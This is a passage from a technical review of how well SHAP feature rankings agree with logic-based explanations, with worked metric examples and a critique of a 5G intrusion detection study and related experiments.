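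That assumption can inflate the scores of short lists. Two complete rankings of the same features always overlap fully at the last depth, and extrapolation extends this full overlap to all later depths. For a list of five features and its exact reverse, the extrapolated RBO is 0.15 at a persistence of 0.5 but 0.74 at 0.9.

For the alert rule, the extrapolated RBO, averaged over the possible orders of tied inputs, is 0.80 at a persistence of 0.5 and 0.90 at 0.9. These values are much higher than the tau-b of 0.14 for the same rankings because x1 comes first in both. RBO can also be lower than tau-b. If two rankings of eight features differ only in the order of the top two, tau-b is 0.93, but RBO at a persistence of 0.5 is 0.50. A low RBO may therefore reflect a swap between two features with almost equal scores.

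The score also depends on the depth to which the lists are compared. Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, compared SHAP's TreeExplainer with TreeInterpreter, a tool that credits features only in the order in which a tree tests them. For a model that predicts how long database queries take, the median RBO was 0.77 over all features, 0.65 for the top five and 0.61 for the top three. With equal weight on each depth, two top-three lists score 0.61, or (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, if they have the same first feature and no others in common. Sharma and colleagues conclude that for more than half of the data points, the lists shared only one of the top three features.

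### Manhattan error

Yu and colleagues also compare the sizes of the scores. They take absolute SHAP scores, scale them to lie between 0 and 1, and add up the differences from recurrence:

error = Σ |s(i) − r(i)|

where s(i) is the scaled SHAP score of feature i and r(i) is its recurrence. Zero is a perfect match. The largest possible error is the number of features, so errors for datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

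For the alert rule, the error depends on how the scores are scaled. Dividing them by the largest score gives an error of 0.89, dividing them by their sum gives 2.00, and stretching them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1 gives 2.15.

A useful benchmark is a blank attribution, which gives every feature a score of zero. Its error is the sum of the recurrences, which equals the average number of features in a minimal explanation. For the alert rule, this is 3.0. If SHAP's error is close to this benchmark, its scores are about as far from the recurrences as the blank attribution's.

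### Coverage in each direction

We can also measure what fraction of SHAP's top features recur often, or what fraction of the often-recurring features rank high by SHAP score. The two fractions can be very different. Let T be the top k features by SHAP score, and F the features whose recurrence is at or above some threshold.

coverage of SHAP's top features = |T ∩ F| / |T|

coverage of recurring features = |T ∩ F| / |F|

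Suppose an alert fires only when 20 independent conditions all hold, and 15 of them hold for nearly all traffic. The only minimal sufficient explanation contains all 20, so each has a recurrence of 100%. SHAP gives most of the credit to the five rare conditions, because learning that a common condition holds hardly changes the expected output. SHAP's top five features all recur often, so the first coverage is 100%. But they are only 5 of the 20 recurring features, so the second coverage is 25%, the highest possible with k = 5.

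*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* reports such a pattern. The logical explanations included all of SHAP's top-ranked features, but SHAP gave scores near zero to several features that appeared in most explanations. Appearing in at least one explanation is also a much weaker condition than appearing often. If 60 of 92 features appear in at least one explanation, then on average 65% of a random selection of features will too.

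The threshold can even reverse which coverage is higher. This is what happens in the alert rule with k = 2, where SHAP's top features are x1 and x2:

| Recurrence threshold | Features that reach it | Coverage of SHAP's top two | Coverage of recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | all five | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| 50% | x1, x3, x4, x5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| 70% | x1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The 5G study's disagreement charts show features above 80% for two datasets but above 30% for the third, so the number of features shown cannot be compared across datasets. Researchers can avoid this by fixing one threshold in advance or reporting coverage at several thresholds.

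### Signed, absolute and positive-only scores

If three features have SHAP scores of +3, −4 and +1, the second ranks first by absolute value and last by signed value. If we keep only positive scores, it drops out. Yu and colleagues used absolute values, the 5G study used only positive scores, and Létoffé and colleagues tried both absolute and signed values. When Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with corrected SHAP scores, the choice between absolute and signed values changed the mean RBO by at most 0.06 on ten of eleven datasets. On the eleventh, which contains DNA sequences, the mean RBO was 0.17 with one order and 0.43 with the other.

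The 5G study leaves out features with negative scores because they did not help to raise the alert. This only makes sense if positive scores support the predicted class. In the income example, positive scores oppose the prediction, so the same filter would keep exactly the wrong features unless one reversed the signs first.

Even with the correct signs, the filter can remove a relevant feature. Suppose a model's score equals its only input, which is 0, 4 or 11 with equal probability, and the model raises an alert when the score is 3 or above. The average score is 5, so an input of 4 has a SHAP score of −1, and the filter would discard it. But an input of 4 is enough to guarantee the alert, so the feature is relevant and its recurrence is 100%.

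### Breaking ties

Sorting software often leaves tied features in column order. If the model never uses some features, they score zero under both methods, and both lists then rank them identically. Corsi and Urbano show that this kind of tie-breaking inflates RBO, and that breaking ties at random adds noise. They work out three alternatives:

- If tied items really are equal, they all take the top position of their group.
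- If the true order is unknown, one can average the overlap over every possible order.
- One can also correct that average for the information lost to ties, so that a ranking compared with itself always scores 1.

In their simulations, 54% of items were tied on average, and the treatment of ties changed RBO by more than 0.01 in about 70% of comparisons. For the alert rule at a persistence of 0.5, the three methods give RBO values of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.86, and column order gives 0.82.

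If two features both have a recurrence of 60% in a complete count, they are truly tied, so the first method suits them. The second or third method is more suitable for a partial count, where two features may tie only because the program stopped early.

### Averaging over predictions

Yu and colleagues compute agreement for each prediction and then average the results. The 5G study instead averages SHAP scores over an attack class and compares them with the class's pooled recurrence counts. Averaging before comparing can turn perfect agreement into complete disagreement, as with these two features in three alerts:

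| | SHAP score of a | SHAP score of b | Recurrence of a | Recurrence of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 10 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Alert 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Alert 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Average | 4 | 1.7 | 67% | 83% |

The methods agree on the more important feature in every alert, but in the averages SHAP ranks feature a first and recurrence ranks feature b first. One large SHAP score can dominate an average, whereas recurrence can't exceed 100%. Averaging can also hide disagreement if the methods differ on individual alerts in ways that cancel out.

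### Agreement by chance

Two random top-k lists drawn from m features share k²/m features on average. For top-5 lists, that average is 0.27 if the model has 92 features, as in one of the 5G datasets, and 3.1 if it has 8. An overlap of three is therefore far above average with 92 features but slightly below it with 8. In one test, Krishna and colleagues compared top-5 lists drawn from only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random ones share 3.6 on average.

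Even this baseline may be too low. If a model with 92 features uses only 30 of them, both methods give the other 62 a score of zero. Two random top-5 lists drawn from the 30 used features share 0.83 features on average, three times as many as lists drawn from all 92.

Tau-b averages zero for random rankings, whatever the number of features. The extrapolated RBO for complete rankings averages

(1 − p^m) / (m × (1 − p))

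At a persistence of 0.9, two random rankings of the same features have an expected rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.71 for 8 features and 0.53 for 15. Yu and colleagues use datasets with both numbers of features, so the same RBO could be below chance for one dataset and above it for another.

The next table compares the results for the alert rule with the average result after randomly shuffling one method's scores among the five inputs. The table uses the version of RBO that averages over the orders of tied inputs.

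| Measure | Alert rule | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity of the top two | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.14 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| RBO, persistence 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| RBO, persistence 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Manhattan error, scores divided by the largest (lower is better) | 0.89 | 1.05 |

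The highest agreement figure, 0.90, is only slightly above its chance level. The RBO of 0.80 is well above chance, but most of that comes from x1 being first in both lists.

### What a study should report

For others to interpret an agreement figure, a study should report at least the following:

- the number of features, and how many of them the model uses
- whether SHAP explains the margin or the probability, and whether the ranking uses absolute, signed or positive-only scores
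- whether the recurrences are exact or partial, and how many predictions the researchers left out
- the measure and its settings, including k or the persistence and depth, any extrapolation or scaling, and the treatment of ties
- coverage in both directions, with the recurrence threshold
- whether the researchers compared the rankings for each prediction or only after averaging, and how much agreement varied between predictions
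- the value that the same measure gives by chance

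## What did the 5G intrusion detection study find?

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani posted *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* in September 2025 and revised it in March 2026. To their knowledge, it is the first realistic trial of logic-based explanations in intrusion detection. Nadjm-Tehrani helped to develop VoTE-XAI, the logic-based tool they tested. They found that SHAP and VoTE-XAI often highlight different features for the same attacks, and they mostly count this against SHAP. Their examples of divergence are clear, but their case against SHAP is weaker, partly because of how they measured the divergence and partly because of what some of the features record.

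### Three detectors and 268 alerts

The researchers trained one XGBoost model on each of three datasets. Each model only classifies traffic as attack or benign, but the researchers grouped the alerts by type of attack when they analysed the explanations.

| Dataset | Attacks | Features | Attack classes | Alerts explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | floods, slow-rate attacks and port scans | 92 | 8 | 88 |
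| MSA | fake base stations and multi-step attacks on phone signalling | 478 | 10 | 80 |
| PFCP | floods of commands that open, change or close data sessions in the 5G core | 83 | 4 | 100 |

Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues recorded the first of these on a working test network in Oulu, Finland (*5G-NIDD*, 2022). Small Raspberry Pi computers attacked a single server while phones on the same network streamed, browsed the web and transferred files.

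Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explained only attacks that the detectors had caught and kept the sample small enough to check every explanation by hand. All three detectors were more than 99% accurate on test data, but the MSA detector had only 186 benign test samples and raised a false alarm on 34 of them.

TreeExplainer gave each feature of each alert a SHAP score, and the researchers kept the positive scores. They used VoTE-XAI to compute one minimal explanation for each alert and, as a separate task, all minimal explanations for each alert. They pooled the explanations within each attack class and ranked features by their share of the pooled explanations.

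### Length and speed

| | 5G-NIDD | MSA | PFCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a positive SHAP score | 20–25 | 59–90 | 16–20 |
| Features in one minimal explanation | 6–15 | 27–41 | 4–6 |
| Mean time for SHAP | 0.032 s | 0.034 s | 0.03 s |
| Mean time for one minimal explanation | 0.002 s | 0.0017 s | 0.001 s |
| Time for all minimal explanations | 0.5–9 s per alert | about 17 hours per attack class | 0.6–1.8 s per alert |

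A single minimal explanation was much shorter than SHAP's list on every dataset, and VoTE-XAI found it at least 16 times faster. But the SHAP list includes every feature with a positive score, however small, because the researchers wanted to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. An analyst could keep only the ten highest-scoring features, which would make the list about as short as VoTE-XAI's, but those ten would not be guaranteed to be enough to trigger the alert.

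The logic-based method is faster than SHAP only when it computes a single explanation. On 5G-NIDD, computing the full list of explanations needed for a ranking took roughly 16 to 280 times as long as SHAP. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest using one explanation, or as many as time allows, during an attack and the full list in the investigation afterwards. That seems sensible, but an analyst responding to the attack may see only one of hundreds of valid explanations.

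The researchers stopped the MSA enumeration after one hour, so the shares for this dataset come from partial lists. A partial list can prove that a feature is relevant, but not that it is in every explanation. The 100% shares the study reports for several groups of MSA features might therefore fall if the enumeration ran to the end.

### Stability within an attack class

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that VoTE-XAI gives similar explanations for alerts from the same kind of attack, as analysts might expect, but that SHAP often doesn't. In SYN floods, which tie up a server with half-open connections, the SHAP score for the mean size of the sender's packets ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. In some MSA attacks, a feature scored zero for one alert and much higher for another. VoTE-XAI's results look steadier. On 5G-NIDD, the feature Seq was in every minimal explanation for seven of the eight attack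 classes, and in 85% of them for the eighth.

However, the researchers measured stability differently for each method. For SHAP, they measured how much a feature's score varied between alerts. For VoTE-XAI, they used the pooled share, which is a single number per class and so has no spread between alerts. SHAP scores can also vary a lot without changing the ranking. For example, if the top three features score 8, 4 and 2 for one alert and 4, 2 and 1 for another, their order is the same.

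The pooled percentages in the PFCP results can hide how much individual explanations differ. In one of the floods, the shortest gap between incoming packets (Fwd IAT Min) appears in 92.7% of the explanations, and the three other features that the study highlights appear in about a third each. An average explanation therefore contains about two of these four features. If the full lists resemble the single explanations, which have four to six features, the rest are other features that vary between explanations. Two valid explanations of the same alert could then share little besides Fwd IAT Min. The researchers call these results stable because the percentages hardly differ between the four kinds of flood, but an analyst who sees one explanation per alert may not notice this stability between classes.

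A fairer test would apply the same measure to both methods, such as the average overlap between the top-five lists of two alerts in the same class. Even then, low stability would not always be a fault. Samarakoon and colleagues' slow-rate class combines two attack tools. Slowloris keeps connections open by never finishing its request headers, whereas Torshammer declares a large upload and sends less than it declared. If the detector catches the two for different reasons, their explanations should differ.

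### Where the rankings differ

The researchers illustrate the divergence with six charts, two for each dataset. These are some of the figures they report:

| Attack class | Feature | Share of minimal explanations | Mean SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rate attack (5G-NIDD) | dTtl, time-to-live of packets from the server | 98.4% | 0 or 0.64 |
| Slow-rate attack (5G-NIDD) | ECO, whether the flow is a ping | 92.3% | 0.24 |
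| SYN scan (5G-NIDD) | dTtl | 97% | 0 |
| SYN scan (5G-NIDD) | TotBytes, total bytes in both directions | 91.6% | 0 |
| Session modification flood, DUPL (PFCP) | Fwd IAT Min | 92.7% | 0.81 |
| Session modification flood, DUPL (PFCP) | Bwd Pkts/s, rate of packets sent back | 33.9% | 0.0023 |
| Session modification flood, DUPL (PFCP) | Flow IAT Max, longest gap between packets | 33.7% | 0.0009 |

The feature dTtl records time-to-live, a counter that each router on a packet's route lowers by one. For slow-rate attacks, the study gives dTtl a SHAP score of 0 in its discussion of the charts but 0.64 in a summary table. SHAP scores on this dataset go as high as 8.28, so they must be on the scale of the margin, in log odds. A score of 0.64 would then nearly double the odds of an attack. That is small compared with the mean scores of 3.1 to 4.3 for Seq, but it would mean that SHAP did not overlook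 dTtl. The discrepancy matters because dTtl is the study's most striking example.

The zeros are also hard to interpret because the researchers left out negative scores. If TotBytes had a negative score for SYN scans, it could appear in their results as 0. A negative score is quite possible, since a scan transfers little data and the detector may associate attacks with large volumes. It would mean that the low byte count made the flow look more benign. The signed scores would show whether TotBytes had this effect or none.

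SHAP may also have assigned the importance to a related feature instead, since the dataset includes a hop count that follows directly from dTtl. Another possibility is that both methods are correct, because a feature can be necessary for a guarantee even if it hardly changes the average output.

The study has no fixed standard for a low SHAP score. In the MSA results, a feature with a mean score of 0.09 is listed among those SHAP found important for one attack. In the same results, means of about 0.14 and 0.11 count as examples of SHAP underrating features that appear in every explanation VoTE-XAI found. Scores for different attacks may not be comparable, but ranks would have made the comparison easier to judge, because a feature with a mean of 0.14 could be fifth or fiftieth.

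### Signs of agreement

SHAP and VoTE-XAI also agree a good deal. For 5G-NIDD, the researchers list the features that each method found important across attack types. SHAP's list is Seq, Offset and the time-to-live of packets from the sender (sTtl), and VoTE-XAI's list has the same three.

They also report that each of SHAP's top-ranked features appeared in at least one of VoTE-XAI's explanations. This is a weak test when there are hundreds of explanations, but it bears on Huang and Marques-Silva's criticism that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. In this study, all of SHAP's top-ranked features were relevant. The one-hour limit on MSA does not affect this finding, since further explanations could not make a relevant feature irrelevant.

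The choice of threshold affects how much agreement the charts show. For PFCP, the researchers lowered it from 80% to 30% for display. Of the PFCP features they report for the DUPL flood, only Fwd IAT Min would pass the 80% threshold, and it rates highly under both methods, so the chart would have shown agreement. At 30%, the chart also includes features that have almost no SHAP importance and appear in only a third of the explanations.

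The charts also select features that VoTE-XAI ranks highly and then show their SHAP scores. Selecting SHAP's top features instead would have shown a different kind of divergence. In the PFCP results, the source IP address has mean SHAP scores of 0.51 to 0.83 and the destination IP address has 0.55 to 0.69. These are among the highest scores on that dataset, but neither address is on the researchers' list of the most important features according to VoTE-XAI. A security team would probably want to know that its detector relies on addresses, since an attacker can change them. Samarakoon and colleagues removed addresses from their models because an address alone could identify an attack.

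Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani don't give an overall coefficient of agreement, but they report that in every attack class, SHAP gave a score near zero to at least one of VoTE-XAI's top features. A typical 5G-NIDD explanation has 6 to 15 features, and an MSA one has many more, so a single exception is weak evidence of how well the two methods agree overall. An overall figure could have been high or low, depending on the measure. Rank-biased overlap with a low persistence would reward the agreement on Seq, while coverage of the recurring features would penalise SHAP for the low scores of dTtl and ECO. Without such figures for all 22 classes, readers can't tell how typical the charts are.

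### The researchers' interpretation

Before presenting their results, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani decided that high agreement would mean SHAP was in line with the logical explanations. Low agreement would suggest that SHAP might mislead analysts, because the logical explanations are known to be sound. Under this rule, no result could count against VoTE-XAI.

The first version of the paper contained a conjecture in favour of logic. The revision is framed more neutrally, as an examination of SHAP's merits in light of recent criticism. This is an improvement, but it doesn't change which features appear in the charts or which scores the researchers discarded. For the design to be neutral, the researchers would also have to state in advance what result would cast doubt on the logical ranking.

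The researchers specify that a minimal explanation is sound with respect to the model's classification of attacks, which can be wrong. VoTE-XAI could give a sound explanation for each of the 34 false alarms on MSA. The features in a sound explanation guarantee the detector's output, but they don't necessarily reveal how the attack works, and a feature that appears in more explanations doesn't necessarily deserve more of an analyst's attention.

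The researchers argue that several features with high shares and low SHAP scores match attack indicators described in other security research. Their main example is SynAck, the delay between a request to open a connection and the server's reply. It is a recognised sign of scanning and of attacks that abuse the opening handshake. It appears in many of the explanations for SYN floods and SYN scans, but SHAP gives it a mean score near zero. The researchers contrast this with the higher scores SHAP gives to generic features such as byte counts.

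This is the best argument in the paper for preferring VoTE-XAI, because it relies on evidence outside both methods. It would be stronger if the researchers had drawn up the list of indicators before seeing the results and had also checked SHAP's top features against it. They judge the same feature differently depending on which method picked it. They treat byte counts as generic when SHAP ranks them highly, but they treat TotBytes as a subtle indicator that SHAP missed when it appears in 91.6% of the explanations for SYN scans and has a SHAP score of zero.

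### What the features record

The feature definitions raise further doubts. Samarakoon and colleagues extracted the features from the recorded traffic with a program called Argus, whose manual page, OpenArgus' *RA(1)*, defines each one.

SynAck is defined only for TCP, which opens connections with a handshake. UDP and ICMP have no handshake, yet SynAck also appears in a large share of the explanations for UDP floods, ICMP floods and UDP scans. The shares for these and three TCP attacks range from 72.4% to 93.7%. For a UDP or ICMP flow, the feature can only indicate that there was no handshake to time. The detector's verdict may well depend on that absence, which isn't a sign of handshake abuse.

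The researchers call ECO a critical indicator of slow-rate attacks, but OpenArgus uses the code for ping requests. Slow-rate attacks send web requests over TCP, so ECO should be 0 for them, and the explanations that include it rely on the flow not being a ping. ECO is in 92.3% of the explanations for slow-rate attacks and 96.4% of those for HTTP floods, which also consist of web requests. For ICMP floods, which do consist of pings, it is in at most 10.4%. An analyst who read ECO as a symptom of a slow-rate attack would conclude the opposite of what the explanations mean. SHAP's modest score of 0.24 seems less misleading than ECO's high frequency in the explanations.

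The two methods agree most strongly on Seq and Offset, which may be artefacts of the recording. Seq is Argus's own sequence number, and Offset, according to the Argus manual, is a record's byte position in the file or stream. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani instead describe Offset as the fragmentation offset in the IP header, which would make it a property of the traffic.

Samarakoon and colleagues recorded each attack in a separate session. A typical flood session lasted half an hour, with harmless traffic throughout, but each attacker was active for only ten minutes. A flow's place in the recording could therefore help reveal whether it was part of the attack. When the researchers ranked features by how well each separates attack from benign traffic, Seq came first and Offset second. A model trained on these features could do very well on the test data but much worse on a live network, where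 records are not arranged this way.

Time-to-live could also reveal the label. The attacking computers reached the network through separate modems and all targeted the same server, so the sTtl and dTtl values might partly identify the machines and their positions in the test network, and reflect less of what the traffic was doing.

Both methods may still have explained the detector correctly. If the detector relies on Seq, both are right to rank it highly, and their agreement is useful evidence of a flaw in the data. But such a flaw weakens the case for using attack knowledge to decide between the methods when they disagree. If the detector learned from the quirks of a test network, a faithful explanation should include those quirks, and an explanation that matched the standard account of the attack would be suspicious.

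### False alarms and analysts

An appendix offers some evidence for VoTE-XAI that doesn't depend on matching individual features to known attacks. The researchers examined all 37 false alarms on 5G-NIDD. SHAP mainly highlighted byte counts, packet sizes and sTtl. VoTE-XAI's explanations often included Seq but did not include dTtl, SynAck or the hop count from the server, which were prominent in its explanations of real attacks. If the pattern holds, analysts could give lower priority to alerts whose VoTE-XAI explanations lack those three features. This is still a hypothesis based on only 37 flows from one dataset, and a test on new alerts would show whether it saves any time.

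The researchers used GPT-4o in place of human analysts, giving it the features from each method and asking it to interpret the attack. It often mistook denial-of-service attacks for probing when given SHAP's features, but recognised most of the scans and denial-of-service attacks when given VoTE-XAI's. The researchers call this a limited exercise that cannot replace expert judgement. It also tested whether the features reveal the type of attack, while the detectors only separate attacks from benign traffic. A list of features could therefore explain correctly why the alert went off and still be a poor guide to the type of attack.

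To test the claim that SHAP misleads people, researchers would have to give analysts the same alerts with different explanations and compare how often the analysts find the cause, choose the right response or dismiss a false alarm.

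## What have other experiments found?

The 5G study has no overall coefficient of agreement, but researchers have calculated several on other data, with values ranging from below chance to nearly perfect. Some of these experiments compare SHAP with recurrence, while others compare it with corrected SHAP scores or with statistical tests of whether its top features are sufficient or necessary.

### SHAP against recurrence

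Yu and colleagues introduced recurrence as a measure of importance and made the first systematic comparison in the same paper. They trained boosted trees on 11 tabular datasets, with 25 trees of depth 3 per class, and explained every prediction in the test sets. They computed exact recurrences, ranked features by absolute SHAP score, and averaged the agreement between the two over the predictions in each dataset.

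| Dataset | Kendall's tau | RBO | Manhattan error |
|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 0.27 | 0.55 | 4.49 |
| hungarian | 0.20 | 0.49 | 4.14 |
| heart-statlog | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.71 |
| appendicitis | 0.12 | 0.67 | 2.01 |
| recidivism | 0.12 | 0.44 | 4.76 |
| pima | 0.07 | 0.63 | 3.00 |
| adult | 0.03 | 0.49 | 4.47 |
| cars | −0.10 | 0.66 | 1.40 |
| compas | −0.10 | 0.59 | 2.67 |
| liver-disorder | −0.21 | 0.67 | 2.28 |
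| lending | −0.39 | 0.61 | 1.44 |

The average tau over the 11 datasets is 0.02, about what random rankings would give, but the individual values don't look random. On the lending data, tau averages −0.39 over the whole test set, which means that SHAP and recurrence tend to rank the features in opposite orders.

The RBO for the same dataset is 0.61, which looks like fair agreement. The two figures are compatible because tau counts every pair of features equally, while RBO gives more weight to the top of the list. Suppose two rankings of nine features, the number in the lending data, have the same top feature but list the other eight in reverse order. The top feature is in 8 concordant pairs and the other features form 28 discordant ones, so tau is −20/36, or −0.56. The extrapolated RBO is still 0.71 at a persistence of 0.5 and 0.74 at 0.9. SHAP and recurrence may therefore often agree on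 the most important feature for a loan and disagree about most of the rest.

An RBO of 0.61 is also possible without any agreement at the top of the rankings if the persistence was 0.9. At that value, two random rankings of nine features have an expected RBO of 0.68, and a complete reversal scores 0.55. Yu and colleagues describe the metric but don't give the persistence, so the RBO alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

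In one of their examples of disagreement, the model predicts that a defendant in the compas data, which covers criminal reoffending, will reoffend within two years. The most important feature by recurrence is "Asian", which has the value 0 because the defendant is not Asian. SHAP gives it very little weight because few defendants in the data are Asian, so learning that a defendant is not Asian barely changes the expected output. But the guarantee in a logic-based explanation has to hold for the rare value too.

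Yu and colleagues also tested two logistic regression models that predict whether a software change will introduce a bug. These models are much simpler than boosted trees because the margin is a weighted sum of the features. Even so, tau was 0.00 for one software project and −0.13 for the other, over 500 predictions each. Agreement can therefore be low without complicated interactions between features, as the alert rule already showed.

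Agreement was higher on images. The researchers shrank the images to 10×10 pixels so that they could list every minimal explanation. They explained 15 images per dataset. SHAP's tau was 0.48 for telling the digit 1 from 3, 0.47 for telling 1 from 7, and 0.24 for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

Some of this agreement may come from pixels that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses 40 of the 100 pixels, all of them relevant, and both methods give the other 60 a score of zero. Both methods then rank every used pixel above every unused one. Even if SHAP put the 40 used pixels in random order, tau-b would average about 0.75. A tau of 0.48 could therefore mean that the two methods both separate used pixels from unused ones but agree little about which used pixels matter most.

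For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular tool that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Measured against recurrence, SHAP did about as badly as LIME on the tabular data, where their tau values were always within 0.16 of each other. SHAP did much better on the small images, where LIME's tau was between −0.33 and −0.02.

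Yu and colleagues call the attributions of both tools "quite erroneous". Their closing argument is more careful, as it depends on accepting recurrence as the correct measure of importance. The experiment measures how far SHAP is from recurrence, so it can't show which of the two is the faulty measure.

### SHAP against corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their tool for estimating corrected SHAP scores. This comparison does not test SHAP against recurrence. In the alert rule, the corrected scores ranked the inputs in the same order as SHAP, but recurrence ranked them differently.

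The experiment used 11 datasets and five kinds of model, with 50 predictions per tabular dataset and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The Explanation Game* (2025), an earlier, fuller account, gives the number of features in each dataset. The chance values in the table are the expected scores of random rankings under the same settings (a persistence of 0.5 and a depth of five). Where the mean RBO is a range, it covers the rankings by signed and by absolute SHAP score.

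| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean RBO | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.30 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.30 |
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.04 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.03 |
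| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17–0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That is true of MNIST, but the other ten means are all above chance, most by a wide margin. The baseline may be too low for the boosted trees, which can ignore many of their features. If the coil2000 model used only 30 of its 85 features, chance would be about 0.06, roughly the observed value. The nearest-neighbour models don't have this problem because they normally use every feature to measure distance, and on spambase the mean is 13 times chance.

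At these settings, two lists with different top features score at most 0.47, and two long lists with the same top feature score at least 0.69. For iris, where the lists have only four features, a mean of 0.84 is possible only if the tools agreed on the top feature in at least about 80% of predictions. For coil2000, they agreed on it in at most about 12%.

Scores also varied widely between predictions. On the adult dataset, the mean was about one third, but scores for single predictions ranged from below 0.1 to 0.96, close to the ceiling of 0.97. The mean therefore doesn't show how closely the two rankings agree for a particular person.

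On MNIST, the highest RBO score for any of the 20 images was 0.06, so no image had even one pixel in the top two of both lists. But RBO counts neighbouring pixels as completely different features, even if they belong to the same pen stroke. The SHAP estimates are also imprecise. Corrected SHAP scores add up to 1, so the average over 784 pixels is about 0.0013, and the researchers set nuSHAP to tolerate an error of 0.0015 per score. The order of all but the highest-scoring pixels could therefore be mostly noise.

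The logic-based explanations in this comparison are also weaker than their name suggests, because nuSHAP checks them only against the points that SHAP sampled, not the whole feature space. It counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled point that matches the instance on those features gets the same prediction. *The Explanation Game* acknowledges that such explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. When there are hundreds of features, few sampled points match an instance on even a handful of them, so a small set can count as sufficient simply because no sampled point matches the instance on those features.

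### Are SHAP's top features sufficient or necessary?

Before these comparisons, other researchers tested whether SHAP's top features are sufficient or necessary in a looser, statistical sense. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used programs that search for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let the program change only that feature and recorded how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To test whether a feature was sufficient, they fixed it and let the program change all the others.

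The study tested the necessity and sufficiency of SHAP's three highest-ranked features for 200 predictions in each of three datasets on income and credit. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced counterfactuals. Sufficiency was close to zero on two datasets. On the third, from the lending company LendingClub, it stayed below 20% with the search program DiCE, even for the top feature.

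These results are less bad for SHAP than they sound. A single feature is rarely sufficient in realistic models, and in the toy function x1 AND (x2 OR x3) none is, although SHAP and recurrence agree on the ranking. The necessity test compares one feature with as many as 17 others that can change together. It also disadvantages features with few values, because the program had to find up to eight different counterfactuals. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so its necessity can't exceed 1/8 when eight are required. SHAP's ranking did better, since higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity.

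In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) fixed SHAP's top k features, for k from 1 to 9, drew the other values from the data, and measured how often the model still made the same prediction. They then looked for the set of k features that preserved the prediction most often. On 50 credit applications and 25 emails, the best set preserved the prediction more often on average than SHAP's at every size.

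SHAP could at most have tied in this comparison, because its own set was among the candidates. The result still matters to an analyst who reads SHAP's top five features as a group. SHAP scores features one at a time, and the features with the highest scores don't necessarily make a good set. Two features that carry the same information may both rank highly, although the second adds little once the first is fixed.

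Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, object that Mothilal and colleagues looked only at the top three features and used SHAP only in its standard form. They ranked all the features in three medical datasets, using a linear classifier. To score how sufficient a feature is for a patient's prediction, they take similar patients with the opposite prediction, give them the original patient's value for that feature, and count how many predictions switch to match. To score how necessary it is, they take similar patients with the same prediction, change the feature, and count how many predictions switch away.

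SHAP agreed much better with these sufficiency and necessity scores than with recurrence in Yu and colleagues' tables. Its average tau was between 0.33 and 0.67 for sufficiency and between 0.44 and 0.65 for necessity. The data and models differ between the studies, but a likely reason for the better agreement is that SHAP and these scores both average over cases, so a single unusual input has little effect on either.

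Agreement depended heavily on SHAP's background data, the cases it compares each patient with. On the heart disease data, with the same model and patients, SHAP's tau with sufficiency was 0.21 when the background cases all had the same prediction as the patient and 0.62 when they all had the opposite prediction. A low agreement reported for SHAP is therefore a result for one choice of background data.

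### Disagreement among other methods

Statistical methods often disagree with one another just as much as they do with a logical ranking, which makes low agreement with the logical ranking less remarkable. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, TreeExplainer and TreeInterpreter often disagreed about the top three features, although both explain the same output of the same trees.

Mothilal and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME and with a ranking based on counterfactuals, which scores a feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it. That share is a rough statistical analogue of how often a feature recurs across contrastive explanations. The average scores from SHAP and LIME were strongly correlated on the two datasets with eight features, and less so on German credit. SHAP's correlation with the counterfactual ranking from DiCE was below 0.25 on German credit, and sometimes negative.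 For individual predictions, SHAP and LIME also ranked many features significantly differently, so their agreement on average scores was partly due to averaging.

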